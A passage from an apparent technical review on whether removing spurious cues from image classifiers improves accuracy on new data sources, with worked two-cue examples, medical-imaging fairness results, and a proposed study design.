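| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features deleted using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 units deleted using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any biographies that separated gender from profession. Most of the gain in accuracy came from deleting features, not retraining. Choosing features by the researchers' judgement worked as well as choosing 55 features using gender labels, and gave better accuracy on the worst group. Deleting individual units worked much less well, even when gender labels were used to choose them.

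This is a large gain on a bias-specific test, but the conditions were favourable. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves and had built the dataset around gender, so someone who didn't know which bias to expect might have chosen differently. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and part of a bias could lie there, where inspecting the features wouldn't reveal it.

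Later results with an automated version are much weaker. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same language model and the same collection of biographies. Their program chose the 20 features that contributed most to predicting gender, set them to zero and measured

(accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

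so a score of 1 means that deletion did as well as training on balanced data. By this measure, SHIFT had scored about 0.86 before retraining. The best automated result for professors and nurses was 0.066, and the best results for three other pairs of professions ranged from 0.013 to 0.045.

The program deleted fewer features than SHIFT, took them all from one layer, and had no person to judge them, so this is not a replication. The result does suggest that deleting a few of the features most closely tied to gender isn't enough. One combination that Gadgil and colleagues tried, which pooled eight autoencoders trained from different starting points, scored only 0.021 for professors and nurses. They think the pooled set contained more than 20 near-copies of the gender features, so the classifier could still use the copies that weren't deleted.

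## Does removing a bias help on data from new sources, and why is that hard to confirm?

Removing a bias can raise or lower a classifier's accuracy on photographs from a new source, depending on how well the removed cue predicts the label in those photographs.

Suppose a classifier sorts images into two equally common classes using two cues. In training, the object cue agrees with the label 80% of the time and the background cue 95% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. The best classifier weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 for the object and ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the background. Because the background has the larger weight, it determines the answer whenever the cues disagree. The classifier therefore gives the same answers as one that ignores the object, and its accuracy on new data equals the share of those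 images in which the background cue agrees with the label.

If developers remove the background cue, the classifier follows the object instead. Assuming the object cue stays as reliable as it was in training, these are the results in percentages:

| Background's reliability in the new source | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 80 | −15 |
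| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | +75 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 80% in every row, because the original classifier is always wrong when the background matches the wrong class. A classifier can therefore improve greatly on Waterbirds, CelebA and Spurious ImageNet and still become less accurate in use.

Real networks behave in much the same way. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs after giving each class its own JPEG compression setting, a difference that people can barely see. They report that strengthening the link between class and compression raised accuracy on test photographs compressed by the same rule, but strong links lowered accuracy on the original test photographs.

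Experiments with coloured handwritten digits, where colour is usually linked to the label, give a similar result. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods did well on data with the usual link and badly on data where it was reversed. Adding another training source with the reversed link brought the two accuracies much closer together, but adding one with the usual link didn't.

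### Tests at other hospitals

The best evidence from new sources comes from medicine, where a classifier trained at one hospital often does worse at another. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) measured this drop on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes. The average AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates patients who have a condition from those who don't, was 0.87 on data from the original source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere.

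To estimate how much of the original score came from shortcuts, they shuffled the pixels of every X-ray and trained a new network on the scrambled images. Shuffling destroys all anatomy but preserves the overall mix of light and dark, which varies between scanners and wards. A network with nothing useful to learn would score 0.5. The average across all the types of data was 0.73. They then predicted the score at a new site as

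original score − shuffled score + 0.5

For one collection of chest X-rays, this calculation predicts a score of 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.50 = 0.72, and the actual score at a second site was 0.73. The prediction was less accurate in other cases. For heart recordings, it was 0.52, but the actual score was 0.70. For other X-rays, it was 0.72, but the actual score elsewhere was 0.77, only 0.02 below the original score.

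These results suggest that shortcuts inflate many reported scores. They don't show how much removing the bias would help, because Ong Ly and colleagues only estimated it. A network that can no longer use scanner cues might learn more anatomy and improve at the new hospital, or it might only score lower at the old one.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed shortcuts and then tested at other sites. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. They tested these networks on five other collections of X-rays, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

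Their main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in the rate of the error most likely to harm them. That error is a missed diagnosis for disease labels and calling a sick patient healthy for the label "no finding". Networks that encoded more information about patients' age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of up to 0.82.

Removing the shortcut worked on X-rays from Boston. Ordinary networks for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Two methods, group DRO and DANN, closed the gap with little change in AUC. DANN trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the first network's activations, and trains the first to make that prediction fail.

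Fairness in Boston often didn't carry over to the other sites. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related. One network trained in California had almost no gap between men and women there, so a repair based on that data would have had almost nothing to correct. In Boston, however, the same network wrongly declared sick women healthy more often than sick men, by 3.2 percentage points.

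More encouragingly for repair, DANN gave the smallest external gaps of the methods tested, averaged over 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on data from the original source. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but they seem to have compared 1,000 resamples of the same 42 settings, which would greatly overstate the certainty.

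This is evidence that removing a shortcut can make a classifier fairer at new sites, but it doesn't show that the classifier becomes more accurate there. AUC in Boston and AUC elsewhere were highly correlated for every task and attribute. The repairs barely changed AUC in Boston, so they probably barely changed it elsewhere.

### One shortcut in place of another

Removing one bias can increase the errors that another causes. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and introduces a test called UrbanCars, in which each image shows a car pasted onto a background with a second object added. In training, 95% of city cars have a city background, and 95% have an object such as a fire hydrant beside them. Country cars have rural backgrounds and objects such as cows at the same rates. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images.

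Li and colleagues also found a natural example in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of the validation ones do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it labelled other things as cartons. Its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

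Training a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, which discourages it from relying on texture, had mixed effects on its reliance on the watermark. It gained 52 points on cartons when the watermark appeared, and by that measure it relied on the watermark more than the ordinary network did. But its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, which suggests it relied on the watermark less. Li and colleagues conclude from their wider comparison that even methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduce one while strengthening others.

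*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require the second shortcut to become stronger. In a simplified linear model, each cue has a fixed weight, and removing one cue leaves the other weights unchanged. But the removed cue may have been outweighing another misleading cue, which can then change the model's prediction.

To see how much this can matter, add a watermark to the two-cue example, with a reliability of 90% in training and therefore a weight of ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The weights are now 1.39 for the object, 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the watermark. Any two outweigh the third, so the classifier follows the majority. Suppose that in a new source neither the background nor the watermark has anything to do with the class, so each is right half the time. The classifier is right if the object is right and at least one other cue agrees, or if the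 object is wrong and both other cues are right:

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

After developers remove only the background, the watermark outweighs the object and accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, even though the background no longer helped predict the class in the new source. Removing the watermark as well would raise accuracy to 80%.

Alavi tested the explanation on real bird photographs with a background that matched the class 95% of the time and a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. Retraining with randomly swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds for which only the watermark was misleading. Retraining with random watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds for which only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still improved, from 66.5% with neither cue removed to 93.4% with the background cue removed, 85.8% with the watermark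 cue removed and 98.2% with both removed.

The effect was much larger in a test on cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, such as coloured borders. After Alavi removed four of the cues, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the remaining cues were misleading. The cues were easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog, so this is an extreme case. All these experiments tested known cues on images built for the purpose, so they show how a repair could fail on a new source but not how often it does.

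Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Making networks less sensitive to JPEG compression also made them less sensitive to other traces, such as those of resizing and the camera model. They report that this can improve accuracy on new kinds of data. The two findings may be compatible. Compression and resizing both leave faint marks in the pixels, so a network may detect them in similar ways, whereas a fire hydrant and a city street look little alike. If so, removing one bias would tend to weaken others of the same kind and expose those of a different kind.

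Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, also report better results on new data after dropping unreliable features. To find the part of a network that recognises a class, called a circuit, they run a search on many random subsets of that class's photographs and keep only the units it selects consistently. For "African crocodile", this kept units for teeth and left out one for a bird that appeared in some of the photographs. On four collections that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than circuits found in the usual way. But both kinds of circuit are simplified versions of a network, and removing the bird unit from the full network might not make it more accurate.

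### Accuracy on familiar and new photographs

Other studies compare many classifiers on familiar and new data without repairing a particular bias. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the two accuracies usually rise together, and that classifiers fall close to a line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. This held for versions of ImageNet, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras, and across network designs and training set sizes. The relation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples in the Camelyon17 collection.

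This gives reason to doubt that a repair will help, because several of the repairs tested on Waterbirds and CelebA lowered average accuracy by two to five points. On a line like this, a classifier that loses accuracy on familiar photographs would usually lose it on new ones too. A repair could still help by moving a classifier off the line, but that has to be demonstrated. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) also reported discouraging results. Across seven collections that each contained several kinds of data, carefully run ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new conditions.

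Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these tests can't reveal the benefit of removing a spurious feature, because the feature's relation to the label doesn't change in a way that hurts a classifier relying on it. If ponds accompany waterbirds in both the familiar and the new photographs, a classifier that uses ponds will do well on both. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a test can measure reliance on a spurious feature. Under those conditions, there shouldn't be a strong positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data.

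I find this convincing as an account of what the tests measure, but it doesn't settle whether repairs help in practice.

In the two-cue example, this amounts to testing only on data where the background's reliability has fallen below 80%. Removing the background always helps on such data, but a user needs to know whether the background will be that unreliable in their own photographs.

An average over mixed photographs can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the biased classifier relies on the background, which indicates the right answer in 95% of 900 new photographs but in only 5% of another 100. It scores 86% overall, compared with 80% for the repaired classifier. On the 100 unusual photographs, however, it scores 5% and the repaired one still scores 80%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*,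 searched widely used tests for such groups of photographs. They found some with a recognisable common theme in which higher accuracy on familiar data no longer went with higher accuracy on new data.

Training on many kinds of misleading cue can produce the same trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, varying the share of training examples with a misleading cue, and tested them on types of cue that were absent from training. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on these unseen types and less accurate on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models may have learned a new shortcut. They may have learned to answer against whatever the context suggested.

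### Why a benefit is hard to confirm

None of the activation-maximization studies discussed so far finds a bias in a synthesised picture, repairs it, and then tests the repaired classifier on external data. *DEXTER* and Neuhaus and colleagues come closest, but both tested their repairs on images chosen or built around the bias. Tagade and Rumbelow did not attempt a repair.

Tests built around a known bias are also unusually favourable to bias-removal methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) points out that in Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, the spurious feature is simple and its relation to the label changes sharply. Methods that work on these datasets may do worse when the difference between sources is subtle and involves many features, as it probably does between two hospitals. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that a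 classifier can pass such a test by switching to another shortcut that nobody has identified.

Ordinary held-out photographs may not reveal a benefit either. As Păduraru and colleagues note, most collections lack the cases that Waterbirds deliberately includes, where the cue appears without the class or the class without the cue. Such cases may also be rare when the classifier is used. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of empty bird feeders "hummingbird", and one photograph in 1,000 shows an empty feeder. A perfect repair would correct 0.06% of its answers. This could matter a lot to someone who monitors feeders, but it would be almost impossible to detect in the overall accuracy of an ImageNet classifier.

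Developers also rarely know what the new data will be like. Some methods predict a classifier's accuracy on new photographs without labels, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail when the data contain strong spurious correlations. Developers then need labelled photographs from the new source to measure accuracy. But according to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require developers of medical AI to test it on outside data.

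It can be hard to find a source that is really new to models trained on billions of web images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined CLIP, which is known for coping well with unfamiliar styles. When CLIP was trained on only natural photographs or only artistic renditions, its performance on the other kind dropped to about the level of ImageNet classifiers. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise seems to come from having seen both kinds. The same problem affects biases. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in the web images used to train versions of CLIP, and those versions also relied on the watermark.

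Viewers may be unable to recognise some biases in a synthesised picture. Stojnić and colleagues found that web photographs about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land, and that networks can learn from such differences. A repair based on visible features would leave these cues in place, and images from a new source with different cameras could then cause errors unrelated to the bias that developers removed.

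A cue that looks spurious may carry useful information. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where ignoring a patient's sex would discard a real cause. A repair that narrows the fairness gap can also do harm that a single accuracy figure could fail to show. For "no finding", their fairer networks had lower average precision, and the reliability of the networks' predicted probabilities differed more between groups.

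Retraining usually changes more than the bias. If developers add 1,000 photographs of llamas in open fields, they also give the classifier more llamas to train on, in more poses and from more cameras. Results on coloured digits in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggest how much extra data alone can help. With 500 training images, an ordinary network scored 69% when the colours changed, and a comparison network given grey digits scored 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90% and 93%. Quadrupling the data therefore added 21 points to the ordinary network's score, while removing colour added 13 points with 500 images and only three with 2,000.

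Finally, two networks trained in the same way can differ in accuracy by more than the effect of a repair. In Alavi's experiments, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO on CelebA had a standard deviation of 3.8 points over three runs. When a program discovered the biases and generated the edited images itself, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. Comparing one repaired network with one original could easily make a harmful repair look helpful, or the reverse.

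### A study that could answer the question

A direct test would start with biases that activation maximization suggests and that real photographs have confirmed. Take a classifier that associates llamas with fences. Researchers would train several versions that differ only in the photographs they add:

| Version | Added photographs |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Targeted repair | 500 llamas in open fields and 500 other animals behind fences |
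| Equal extra data | 500 llamas and 500 other animals in their usual settings |
| Random feature | 500 llamas and 500 other animals, chosen to break any link between llamas and an unrelated feature, such as cloudy skies |
| Other diagnosis | The same number, chosen to break a bias found by examining the classifier's mistakes |

All the added photographs should come from the same sources, and the external tests should use different ones. The difference between the original and the targeted repair includes the benefit of extra data, so the gain from equal extra data must be subtracted to find the effect of breaking the link with fences. The random-feature version checks whether any deliberate rearrangement of the data helps. The last version tests whether activation maximization finds biases more worth repairing than those developers could find without it.

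Alavi's experiments show why the random control matters. Retraining with randomly chosen edits raised worst-group accuracy on the watermarked birds from 66.5% to 76.3%, so about 10 of the 32 points gained with targeted edits didn't depend on choosing the right edits. The choice of control feature also affects the results. When Alavi compared suspected biases with minor changes such as flips and crops, 10 of 30 irrelevant edits were wrongly identified as biases. None were after Alavi compared them with irrelevant edits of the same type, such as swapping one background for another of the same kind.

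Before testing, the researchers should publish their predictions, the measure they will use and the rule for choosing among trained networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without such a rule is incomplete, because choosing settings after looking at the new data would give it an unfair advantage. The rule should use only data from the original source, as in the study by Yang and colleagues.

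The researchers could predict whether accuracy will rise or fall on each external source, rather than only that it will improve. To do this, they could label a sample from each source, measure how reliably fences indicate llamas there, and apply the reasoning in the two-cue example. They should include some sources where the cue remains reliable. If accuracy fell on those sources and rose where the cue had become unreliable, this would be much stronger evidence than an average gain, because extra data would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

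The number of training runs needed depends on how much their results vary. Alavi reports a standard deviation of 1.4 points for ordinary training on Waterbirds. With that much variation, a study needs about eight runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 3.8 points, it needs about 57. Overall accuracy probably varies less than worst-group accuracy, so a pilot with a few runs should come first to estimate the variation.

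Each external test also needs enough photographs. If every version of the classifier is tested on the same photographs, only those that one version gets right and another gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up 6% of the set, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy takes about 1,200 photographs. The set should include enough llamas and enough fences without llamas to report accuracy on each separately, since a change confined to one class would barely affect the total.

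More photographs from one source can't replace more sources, because the effect of a repair may differ between a farm's security camera and a tourist's phone. If a repair made no difference on average and performance on each source were equally likely to rise or fall, the results for five sources would all move in the same direction about 6% of the time. With six sources, the figure drops to about 3%, so six is a sensible minimum for a claim about new sources in general. The researchers would also need to repeat the study for several biases, chosen before anyone knows which repairs work, because llamas and fences may be an unusually easy case.
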